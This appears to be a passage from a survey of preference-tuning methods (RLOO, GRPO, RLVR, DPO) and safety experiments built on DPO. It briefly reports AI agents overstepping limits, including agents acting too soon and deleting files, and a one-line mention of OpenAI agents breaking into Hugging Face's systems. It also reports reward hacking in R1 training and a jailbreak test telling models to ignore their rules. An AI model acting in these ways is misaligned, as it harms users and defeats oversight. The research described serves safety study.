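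The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's answer to the dataset's own.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
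| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with two answers per prompt roughly matched RAFT with four, because RAFT trains only on the best answer and RLOO learns from all of them. RLOO clearly beats DPO with Pythia. With Llama its lead is about two points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about three points on each win rate, measured on 1,000 test prompts.

The PPO figures are probably too low. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about a sentence, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. This suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run. Other groups that tuned PPO carefully in 2024 found that it outperformed DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges and did not study over-optimisation of the reward model.

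### Scoring each answer against its group

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in the same month. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The average replaces the value network, which, according to the paper, uses a lot of memory and is hard to train accurately.

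GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate one for each token. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

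RLOO's weights for the same group were 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67, in the same proportions as GRPO's, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If the four rewards were 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, RLOO would barely change the policy, but GRPO would give the best answer an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41, almost as strong an update as before. Near-ties can therefore make GRPO train on noise in the reward model's scores.

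DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT, sampling 64 answers to each of 144,000 maths questions. A reward model still scored the answers. The accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

### Replacing the reward model with a checker

For some tasks, a program can score the model's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward for a maths problem comes from comparing the final answer with the known one, and the reward for code comes from running its tests. Lambert credits the Tülu 3 team with the name. RLVR has no learned reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit, though the policy can still exploit a badly written test.

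A checker usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in a group of four is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which leaves such groups out. The paper also drops the KL penalty to encourage the policy to explore, so training doesn't need a reference model.

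Each removal frees memory. The table extends the earlier memory count for 7-billion-parameter networks, which leaves out activations.

| Method | Networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward, value | 112 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward | 70 GB |
| GRPO with a checker | Policy, reference | 56 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | Policy | 42 GB |

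By this count, GRPO with a checker needs as much memory as DPO, and without the KL penalty it needs as much as SFT. The count somewhat understates GRPO's memory use, because the software that generates the answers often keeps its own copy of the policy, which takes another 14 GB.

### Faster sampling

RLOO and GRPO use less memory than PPO but need more sampling, which already took up most of PPO's running time. PPO can learn from one answer per prompt, while DeepSeekMath's GRPO run used 64.

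Inference engines, which companies use to serve chatbots to many people at once, made this practical. To write a token, a model needs intermediate results for every earlier token in the text. An engine such as vLLM keeps these results in a cache and allocates memory for them in small blocks as each answer grows. This fits more answers on one GPU than reserving room for the longest possible answer, which would waste most of that memory.

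Engines also keep the GPU busy when answers differ in length. Suppose a batch contains four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. With simple batching, the GPU holds four places open for 1,000 steps, enough for 4,000 tokens, but produces only 1,600. An engine immediately gives a finished answer's place to the next prompt. It cannot speed up a single answer much, so the gain comes from generating many answers at once.

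The sampling GPUs can still sit idle while the policy updates. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), TRL mainly runs GRPO one stage at a time, generating answers, scoring them and then updating the policy, so the slowest stage limits the speed. Hugging Face plans a version in which some GPUs generate continuously while others train, as several rival libraries already do. The policy then learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself, which had slightly reduced quality in the Allen Institute's PPO runs.

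### DeepSeek-R1 and the small replications

In January 2025 DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model that competed with the best closed models at reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment, R1-Zero, that started from a base model with no SFT. Training rewarded correct answers in the required format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, later 65,536. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

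For R1 itself, the team added SFT stages and a final round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests. General requests have no checker, so the team returned to reward models. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and similar lengths. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. RLVR had made reinforcement learning more reliable for maths and programming, but had not solved the older problem of learning from preferences.

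DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, or roughly 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours, not counting the base model's pretraining. A university group could not repeat that. But DeepSeek also trained small models to imitate R1's answers and published them, so others could start from a model that already reasoned at length. On 28 January, Hugging Face announced Open-R1, an open project to reproduce the work, and small groups followed.

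*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collected the costs of several such projects for comparison with its own method.

| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 A100-hours, about $4,500 |
| Ma and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model | About 1,536 H100-hours (32 GPUs for two days) |
| Open-RS3 | 96 A40-hours |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different GPUs, most are self-reported, and the reported costs may not include failed runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero published no running times, so the paper had to estimate its cost from the hardware and the training curves. DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 built on DeepSeek's distilled models, so they extended R1's results more than they replicated them.

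By October 2026, a university could nevertheless afford a single experiment. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a modified GRPO run that took 11 hours and 16 minutes, almost the same as plain GRPO, and compared the result with other 1.5-billion-parameter models. Its method beat plain GRPO by 6.0 points over five maths benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.6. DPO still needed much less compute than most of these runs. DeepScaleR used 60 to 120 times as many A100-hours as one of Zephyr's preference-tuning experiments, although its model was much smaller.

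More efficient algorithms made it possible for open groups to return to reinforcement learning, but most seem to have waited for a striking result. RLOO and GRPO were both available from February 2024, yet Lambert describes 2024 as the year DPO dominated open models and places the turn to RLVR in 2025, after R1. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. Open groups also moved to tasks on which DPO had done badly, such as programming, so RLVR did not simply replace DPO on the same tasks.

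### Who maintains the libraries

In 2023 a small group mostly chose between TRL, trlX and RL4LMs. Four libraries now cover much of the open work. Hugging Face published a comparison that includes three of them with TRL v1.0 on 31 March 2026, and the ratings in the last two columns are Hugging Face's own.

| Library | Who runs it | Direct preference methods | Infrastructure burden |
|---|---|---|---|
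| TRL | Hugging Face | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and others | Low: works on one GPU |
| OpenRLHF | A community project | DPO only | High |
| verl | Started by ByteDance's Seed team, now a wider community | None | Very high, but tested on a model with 671 billion parameters |
| AReaL | Ant Group and Tsinghua University researchers | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |

AReaL's main feature is asynchronous training, in which generation and updates run separately. Although Hugging Face develops TRL, it rates TRL below OpenRLHF and verl for scale in its comparison. It also reports 3 million downloads of TRL a month, compared with about 100,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. These counts include automatic installations, and verl had more GitHub stars than TRL.

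The libraries reflect their makers' needs. ByteDance trains very large models, and its verl library offers many reinforcement learning algorithms but no direct preference method. TRL, from Hugging Face, offers nearly all of the direct methods because it serves people who mostly have less hardware. The popular fine-tuning tools Unsloth and Axolotl are built on TRL, so changes to it also affect their thousands of users. As in 2023, open groups get working reinforcement learning code largely from companies, but the code is now far better.

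### How TRL ranks the methods

TRL began as a PPO library. Its trainers are now split into a stable group, which Hugging Face promises not to break without warning, and an experimental group, which may change or disappear in any release. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed GRPO, RLOO, DPO, SFT and reward modelling as stable, and PPO as experimental, along with ORPO, KTO and online DPO. It also marked GRPO and RLOO, but not PPO, as working with vLLM. In September, the example scripts in the documentation still loaded PPO from the experimental module.

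Introductions to the library have changed in the same way. An older README, preserved on Ecosyste.ms' *TRL* page, lists SFT, PPO and DPO in its opening sentence. It dates from August 2025 or later, because it announces support for OpenAI's GPT OSS models. By August 2026, the README for Hugging Face's *TRL* listed SFT, GRPO and DPO, describing DPO as "popular" and GRPO as more memory-efficient than PPO. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* page introduces the library with the same three methods and describes its examples as the "most popular trainers".

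This ranking reflects use and upkeep, not the quality of the trained models. Hugging Face promotes a method when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. RLOO and GRPO share much of their code almost line for line, so maintaining both takes little extra work. PPO is in the experimental group and needs a value network and a more complicated training loop, but its placement does not contradict the 2024 studies in which it beat DPO. Still, small groups will tend to use what the library supports.

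### Rollouts that take an hour

While these tools made small runs cheaper, the largest runs grew. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, slides for a Cornell talk dated 20 November, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements". He compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023 and thinks the problem is solvable with a lot of funding and commitment.

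One cause is the length of a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. On a maths problem the model writes one long answer, but on a software project it writes some code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. Lambert's slides show median durations for a million rollouts from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI.

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
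| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Lambert summarises these medians as about an hour or more, which fits the last three rows but not the others. The difference matters for any method that compares a group of answers, because sixteen attempts of median length at a software task take about 25 hours of running time in total, while sixteen at a maths problem take less than two. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing bill.

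The slides name other sources of overhead too. Long rollouts enlarge the cache of intermediate results, so fewer rollouts fit on each GPU. Tasks without a checker often need another language model as a grader, which brings back overhead that RLVR had removed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

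Lambert cites estimates from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. These figures are best read as a rough indication of direction, because the later quarters are projections, Lambert got the numbers through a news site, and neither company has to publish them.

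Open projects give firmer evidence, though on a smaller scale. The reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter open model, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or some 150,000 GPU-hours, more than R1-Zero's. The team had substantial funding but ran out of computing, and Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, says the results were still improving when it had to stop.

### Where DPO sits now

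Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. He does not say how he measured this, but his figure is not far from the share in the Allen Institute's 2024 experiments. That makes DPO attractive to a group that cannot afford the remaining gains, and a natural middle stage for one that can, as in Olmo 3.

DPO's place in the newest recipes is less certain. Lambert and Timbers describe a 2026 pattern in which a developer trains many specialist models and merges them into one. In Lambert's account, the developer first trains a shared SFT model, then a specialist teacher for each subject, and finally a single student that learns from all the teachers on answers it writes itself. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the scheme, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Lambert says the teachers come from older-style recipes, so a team could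 still use DPO to train one of them, but the final stage has no preference pairs for DPO to learn from.

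## Safety experiments built on direct preference methods

By 2026, large developers had found better methods than DPO, but safety researchers don't usually need the best possible model. Two versions of a model that differ in one known way are often more useful to them, because they can compare the versions' behaviour or internals. DPO produces such a pair with little compute, and the frozen reference model serves as the control.

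### Whether training removes toxic behaviour

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether DPO deletes a model's ability to write toxic text or only stops the model from using it. They studied GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, small enough to inspect neuron by neuron.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" used direct preference optimization to make GPT-2 less toxic, and needed no annotators for the preference pairs. The chosen answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. The rejected answer came from the same model, steered towards toxic wording with a classifier trained on 561,808 labelled comments. This gave 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell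 from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss of fluency.

Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the text so far and then adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors promoted insults and swear words. DPO had barely changed these vectors or any of the model's other weights, but many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the representation enough that the toxic neurons fired less. To check this explanation, the researchers made seven of those neurons respond more strongly. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, which showed that DPO had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

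In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues tested how general this account was. They trained four models on 24,576 pairs built in the same way, using a different toxicity scorer. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activity levels after DPO and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall due to 256 toxic neurons |
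|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, 355M | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |

DPO shifted activity across all the neurons. Slightly more than half contributed less to toxicity after tuning, and the rest contributed more. The weights again hardly changed, which supports the original finding that the network keeps the ability to produce toxic text. The idea that DPO mainly suppresses a few toxic neurons fits GPT-2 poorly and fits the larger models even less well.

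### Training on written principles

In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, from 2022, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train on the resulting preferences. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a version with open models and DPO. The team ran Mistral 7B Instruct through these steps on about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's public data, many of them written to provoke bad behaviour. It used half for SFT on the rewritten answers and half for preference pairs, with the rewrite as the chosen answer and the first attempt as the rejected one. As with UltraFeedback, a model replaced human labelers.

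The safety test had only ten prompts. The table shows how many times each model avoided a harmful answer, first with the plain prompt and then with a well-known "jailbreak" text that tells the model to ignore its rules.

| Model | Plain prompt | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional SFT, then DPO | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constitutional SFT only | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

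The constitutional data clearly helped, but DPO did not improve on SFT in this experiment. When the team rewrote the principles to produce sarcastic refusals, DPO raised the jailbreak score from 7 to 9. The team still recommended the SFT version because it found the DPO model "a bit too over-trained and snarky".

Others could reuse the recipe quickly. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, followed it in a one-month course project at four to five hours a week. *contextual constitutional ai*, a LessWrong forum post, used DPO instead of PPO to avoid training a preference model, and used 3,000 of the prompts for each stage.

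The method did not always work well on small models. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied it to Llama 3 8B and cut the success rate of attacks by 40.8%. However, the model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, and some of its answers ended in repeated sentences, which the paper attributes to the model's size. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), Llama-based models made their own answers much safer, but Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify harmful answers. Some critiques even included ways to improve the harmful answer. Part of the gap may come from the earlier step that removed the models' refusals, which damaged Gemma and Qwen more.

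*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop Portuguese models from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 unseen harmful requests. DPO can even reduce refusals, as the experiments on likelihood displacement showed.

### An assistant's character

Companies also train their chatbots' manner and apparent values but publish few details of how they do it. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built what they call the first open implementation of this training. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to study whether a trained character would hold when users tried to break it.

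The team wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and, for safety research, a malicious one. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, generated the chosen answers by responding to prompts given the statements. The small model generated the rejected answers by responding to the same prompts without them. The chosen and rejected answers therefore differed consistently in character, and DPO tends to amplify that kind of difference. The team trained with LoRA and added an explicit KL penalty and a small SFT term to plain DPO. They then ran a round of SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which the tuned model described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

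To test the characters, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and had a classifier guess the persona from the reply. On average, the trained models stayed in character better than models given only a prompt describing the persona, or models whose internal activity the team steered while they generated text. In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, was 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO alone and 0.86 to 0.95 after both stages. DPO accounted for most of the effect, but the self-descriptions made the character noticeably more stable.

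The researchers conclude that the training had little or no effect on general ability, except for the malicious persona, but their figures for Qwen are less reassuring. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than ten points. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the chosen answers and judged coherence, a circularity the team partly acknowledges by calling for human raters. Limited computing power kept every model below 10 billion parameters.

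### Agents that act too soon

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) of UC Berkeley studied harmful actions rather than harmful answers. An agent with access to tools can do damage while following a legitimate request, for example by deleting important files when asked to free up disk space. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 such tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

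He had expected to start with safe models and watch helpfulness training make them unsafe. But all 19 open-weight models he tested did poorly on safety, because they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what the user needed. So he first trained four of them, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to be safe.

To build the preference pairs, he ran 27 models on every task and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half. Two models served as judges, and he always tested with the one that had not scored the training data, so that a model could not do well just by learning one judge's quirks. He ran each combination of settings with three random seeds. He used LoRA throughout because he lacked the memory for even a small comparison with full training.

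After safety training, he ran DPO again for helpfulness and measured how much of the gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Plaut found that 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after helpfulness training. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.0 and safety training alone gave 2.0, safety training followed by helpfulness training would give 1.84. The set-up may have favoured this result, since the safety-trained model was the reference model in the second round. Earlier research on chat models found that cheap tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even with harmless data. Plaut presents his result as applying to a different setting, not as contradicting that research.

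He also found that, across all the training configurations, more safety meant proportionally less helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on the average of the two scores did not avoid this tradeoff. Yet the dataset contained attempts that did well on both, typically by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. He notes that methods designed for several objectives might do better than plain DPO.

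### A separate score for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had worked on this conflict three years earlier at Peking University in *Safe RLHF*, still using reinforcement learning. Their example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a single label for the "better" answer hides one of the two judgments. They therefore asked crowdworkers to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

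The team trained two models on these labels. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model scores harm, and its training pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays under a limit. In practice, PPO maximises

average reward − λ · (average cost + d)

where d sets how strict the limit is. The weight λ rises while the policy's recent answers are too harmful and falls once they are safe enough.

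Suppose a full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a careful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5 and d at 0, the full answer scores 2 and the careful one 1.5, so training favours the full answer. With λ at 1, they score 1 and 2, so training favours the careful one.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca 7B in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model to find new prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model much more helpful than Alpaca. The team also tried seven fixed values for the weight that balances helpfulness against harmlessness. Very high and very low values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate values also did worse than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4.

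The team released its data and code, but called the financial costs "substantial". Each round needed new human labels, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points to the memory and computing needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy model.

A single DPO loss fits this problem poorly for two reasons. Each pair has one winner, so whoever builds the dataset has to settle the balance between helpfulness and safety before training starts. The limit on harm also applies to the answers the policy writes, and offline training never samples any, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model has become safe enough. This makes it hard to use DPO to find how helpful a model can be while its harmful answers stay below a given rate. DPO suits experiments on how a fixed set of examples changes a model, like those on toxicity and character.

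Later methods narrow the gap. *Suan* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which attaches a safety label to each answer and reverses a pair when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO as solving the constrained problem with supervised learning. This removes the need for a cost model and sampling, but the reversal always puts safety first.

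### From small models to frontier systems

None of the main experiments above tuned a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so any claim about frontier systems is an extrapolation. DPO barely altered the weights of four models from different makers, but the specific mechanism found in GPT-2 did not carry over even to Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated sentences and poor self-criticism may be problems of small models, while other effects may grow with size. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), for instance, most character training barely changed what a model internally treats as true, but Maiya and colleagues' method began to instil a worldview in the larger model.

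The trade-off Plaut found between safety and helpfulness may not generalize either. He chose GPT-5 mini as a judge partly because it did well on both, so OpenAI's training had already achieved a combination that his DPO runs did not.

Studies of complete open pipelines come closer to real systems. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined Olmo 2, whose DPO stage used 378,341 public pairs, and found that it had introduced unwanted behaviours, including complying with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distractor. The researchers studied only that behaviour in depth, because verifying each fix meant repeating the whole DPO stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave four variants of a model the same SFT and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs, and the variants that had seen more positive writing about AI in pretraining remained better aligned.

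Safety researchers are also moving from DPO to methods closer to those used by the large laboratories. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained character by on-policy distillation in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. In this method, a student model learns from a teacher model on answers the student writes itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used SFT and then reinforcement learning on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Findings about DPO's effects inside a model apply most directly to open models whose makers used it, such as Olmo 3.

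## Did limited access shape the method?

DPO takes little compute, and a university group invented it. Limited access may link these two facts, but the link could mean several things. Limited access may have led the Stanford group to look for an alternative to PPO. It may have given the alternative its form, with fixed pairs, a supervised loss and small models. Or it may only have affected which method other people later took up.

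The word "shortage" also covers several things, and DPO does not relieve all of them.

| What a group lacked | What DPO does about it | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Halves the memory and removes sampling | More GPUs, smaller models or LoRA |
| Preference data | Nothing, since it needs the same pairs as a reward model | Labels from a language model |
| Working code | Replaces the reinforcement learning with a few lines added to SFT code | A dependable PPO library |

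A group that lacked GPUs would probably have run out of memory or time before it could see PPO's results, while one that lacked working code would probably have been able to run PPO but not get good models from it.

### What led the Stanford group to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues begin their derivation by explaining that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to problems as large as language models, and that they wanted a simple way to train a policy directly on preferences. In the introduction they mention the computation needed to train several models and sample in the loop, and in the abstract they call RLHF "complex and often unstable". Their better-known remark, that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training on preferences, comes in the closing discussion. It describes what the method achieves and doesn't show that limited access had held the group back.

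The researchers' later recollections suggest that DPO came more from the difficulty of using PPO than from its cost, though the evidence is thin. Recall's *Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024) is an automatic summary of a lecture that Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell gave to a Stanford reinforcement learning class. According to the summary, DPO grew out of the group's trouble getting PPO to work on its research problems. It does not mention GPUs at that point. The software garbles technical names and even expands DPO wrongly, so the summary is fair evidence for the gist of the remark but not for its wording. In the abstract for a talk at MIT, Mitchell lists computing cost first among the things that DPO reduces, followed by complex code and possible instability, but he is describing the method's benefits there, not why the group developed it.

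The most direct statement about hardware comes from investors. In *New ideas in AI*, Basta, Abram and Kaufmann (2024) wrote up a talk by Sharma and Rafailov for the venture capital firm Scale Venture Partners. Their first practical point is that "we live in a GPU-constrained world", but the wording is the investors' own. The only advice they quote from the two researchers is "just try DPO first".

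The group's computing power does not look like the obstacle either. Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, which had published Alpaca that March, supplied part of it. In their code's instructions, Rafailov and colleagues describe training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with four 80 GB A100s. SFT took about an hour and a half and DPO about two and three-quarter hours, for a total of 17 GPU-hours, 11 of them for DPO. AlpacaFarm's best PPO runs, at the same university that May, had taken under 16 GPU-hours on a model more than twice the size. Those runs used far fewer pairs, and the figure excludes the reward model, so it does not mean that PPO needed less compute than DPO. But a Stanford group evidently had enough computing power for a single PPO run.

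The DPO team was able to run PPO on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and repeatedly on GPT-2-large, but found the results disappointing. One would expect this pattern if the team lacked working code.

Some of that difficulty may still have come from a lack of computing power. The team improved its PPO baseline for the sentiment experiment partly by collecting a larger batch, 1,024 samples, at each step. Larger batches average out noise, and the Tsinghua group later found that they made PPO much better at programming. A laboratory with many GPUs can use large batches to compensate for mediocre settings and may never learn how fragile those settings are.

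Other groups also had difficulty with PPO. At Stanford, Dubois and colleagues repaired it, while the DPO group developed a direct method. Google's SLiC-HF team had plenty of hardware but also chose a direct method, so difficulty with PPO was enough to prompt that choice even in a rich laboratory. The evidence that a lack of working code prompted DPO is reasonably good, but the evidence that a lack of GPUs did so is weak.

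### Where the supervised loss came from

The DPO paper ends with a statement of each researcher's contributions. Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. Rafailov proposed autoregressive reward models in discussions with Mitchell and later derived the DPO loss. Mitchell wrote the first implementation and ran the first experiments, and Finn, Manning and Ermon supervised. The statement is meant to share out credit and contains no dates or reasons, but it identifies two ideas that went into the project. One of them, weighted regression, was much older than the rush to reproduce ChatGPT.

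In its simplest form, weighted regression samples answers from the reference model, scores them and then minimises

−Σ exp(r(x, y)/β) · log π(y|x)

This is the SFT loss with a weight on each answer. In the earlier example, the reference model writes the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With β at 1, the weights are 2.7, 7.4 and 1. Over a hundred samples, the weights for each answer add up to about 136, 222 and 20, or 36%, 59% and 5% of the total. The best RLHF policy gives the answers these same probabilities, so a model that fits the weighted samples reaches the RLHF optimum through supervised training alone.

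Weighted regression therefore already had a supervised loss and a fixed set of answers. But it needs a reward for every answer, and hence a reward model, and it behaves badly when β is small. With β at 0.1, each copy of the second answer gets about 22,000 times the weight of a copy of the first, so in practice the model trains only on the best samples, much as RAFT does.

Rafailov's proposal, DPO, addressed the need for a separate reward model. An autoregressive reward model presumably scores an answer token by token, the way a language model computes probabilities. DPO's implicit reward has this form because log(π/π_ref) for an answer is a sum over its tokens.

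Rafailov and colleagues credit several earlier papers for the formula behind weighted regression, including Peters and Schaal's 2007 work on robot control and a 2019 paper by Peng and colleagues on off-policy reinforcement learning. An off-policy method can reuse data collected by a different policy, which is valuable in robotics because every new trial takes time. If scarcity shaped the supervised form, it was partly a scarcity of robot trials, which came years before any shortage of RLHF code.

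Two more of the papers that Rafailov and colleagues credit, from 2022 and 2023, had applied the formula to language models. Those researchers still had to estimate Z(x), the sum over every possible answer, which Rafailov and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. DPO removes Z(x) by subtracting one reward from another. A researcher with a thousand GPUs could have thought of this step just as easily, since it requires no hardware.

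A shortage of data does not explain DPO's fixed dataset very well. In RLHF, the human comparisons are already fixed by the time a reward model trains on them. Rafailov and colleagues write that researchers typically learn from a fixed batch of human preferences, unlike in contextual dueling bandits, a setting from learning theory in which labels arrive while the learner is still choosing what to compare. Their general procedure begins by sampling new answers and paying people to label them, but they used public pairs for convenience. The loss also works on newly sampled answers, as online DPO later showed.

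Scarce labels do not seem to have guided DPO's design, since it needs as many preference pairs as a reward model does and, unlike PPO, learns nothing from prompts without labels. The team noticed this and asked in the paper's closing discussion whether a DPO policy could label its own answers. KTO, which accepts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, is closer to what one would expect from a method designed for scarce data.

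Limited hardware most likely affected the size of the models, if it affected anything. By the earlier memory count, DPO needs 8 bytes per parameter before activations, so Meta's LLaMA 65B would take 520 GB, and four A100s hold 320 GB. But Pythia 12B would take only 96 GB, so memory does not explain why the team stopped at 6 billion parameters. They probably did so for convenience, because the summarisation experiment needed a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and CarperAI's was a GPT-J. In any case, the limit applied only to the experiments. Six months later, Ivison and colleagues ran the same loss at 70 billion parameters.

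### Why other groups took it up

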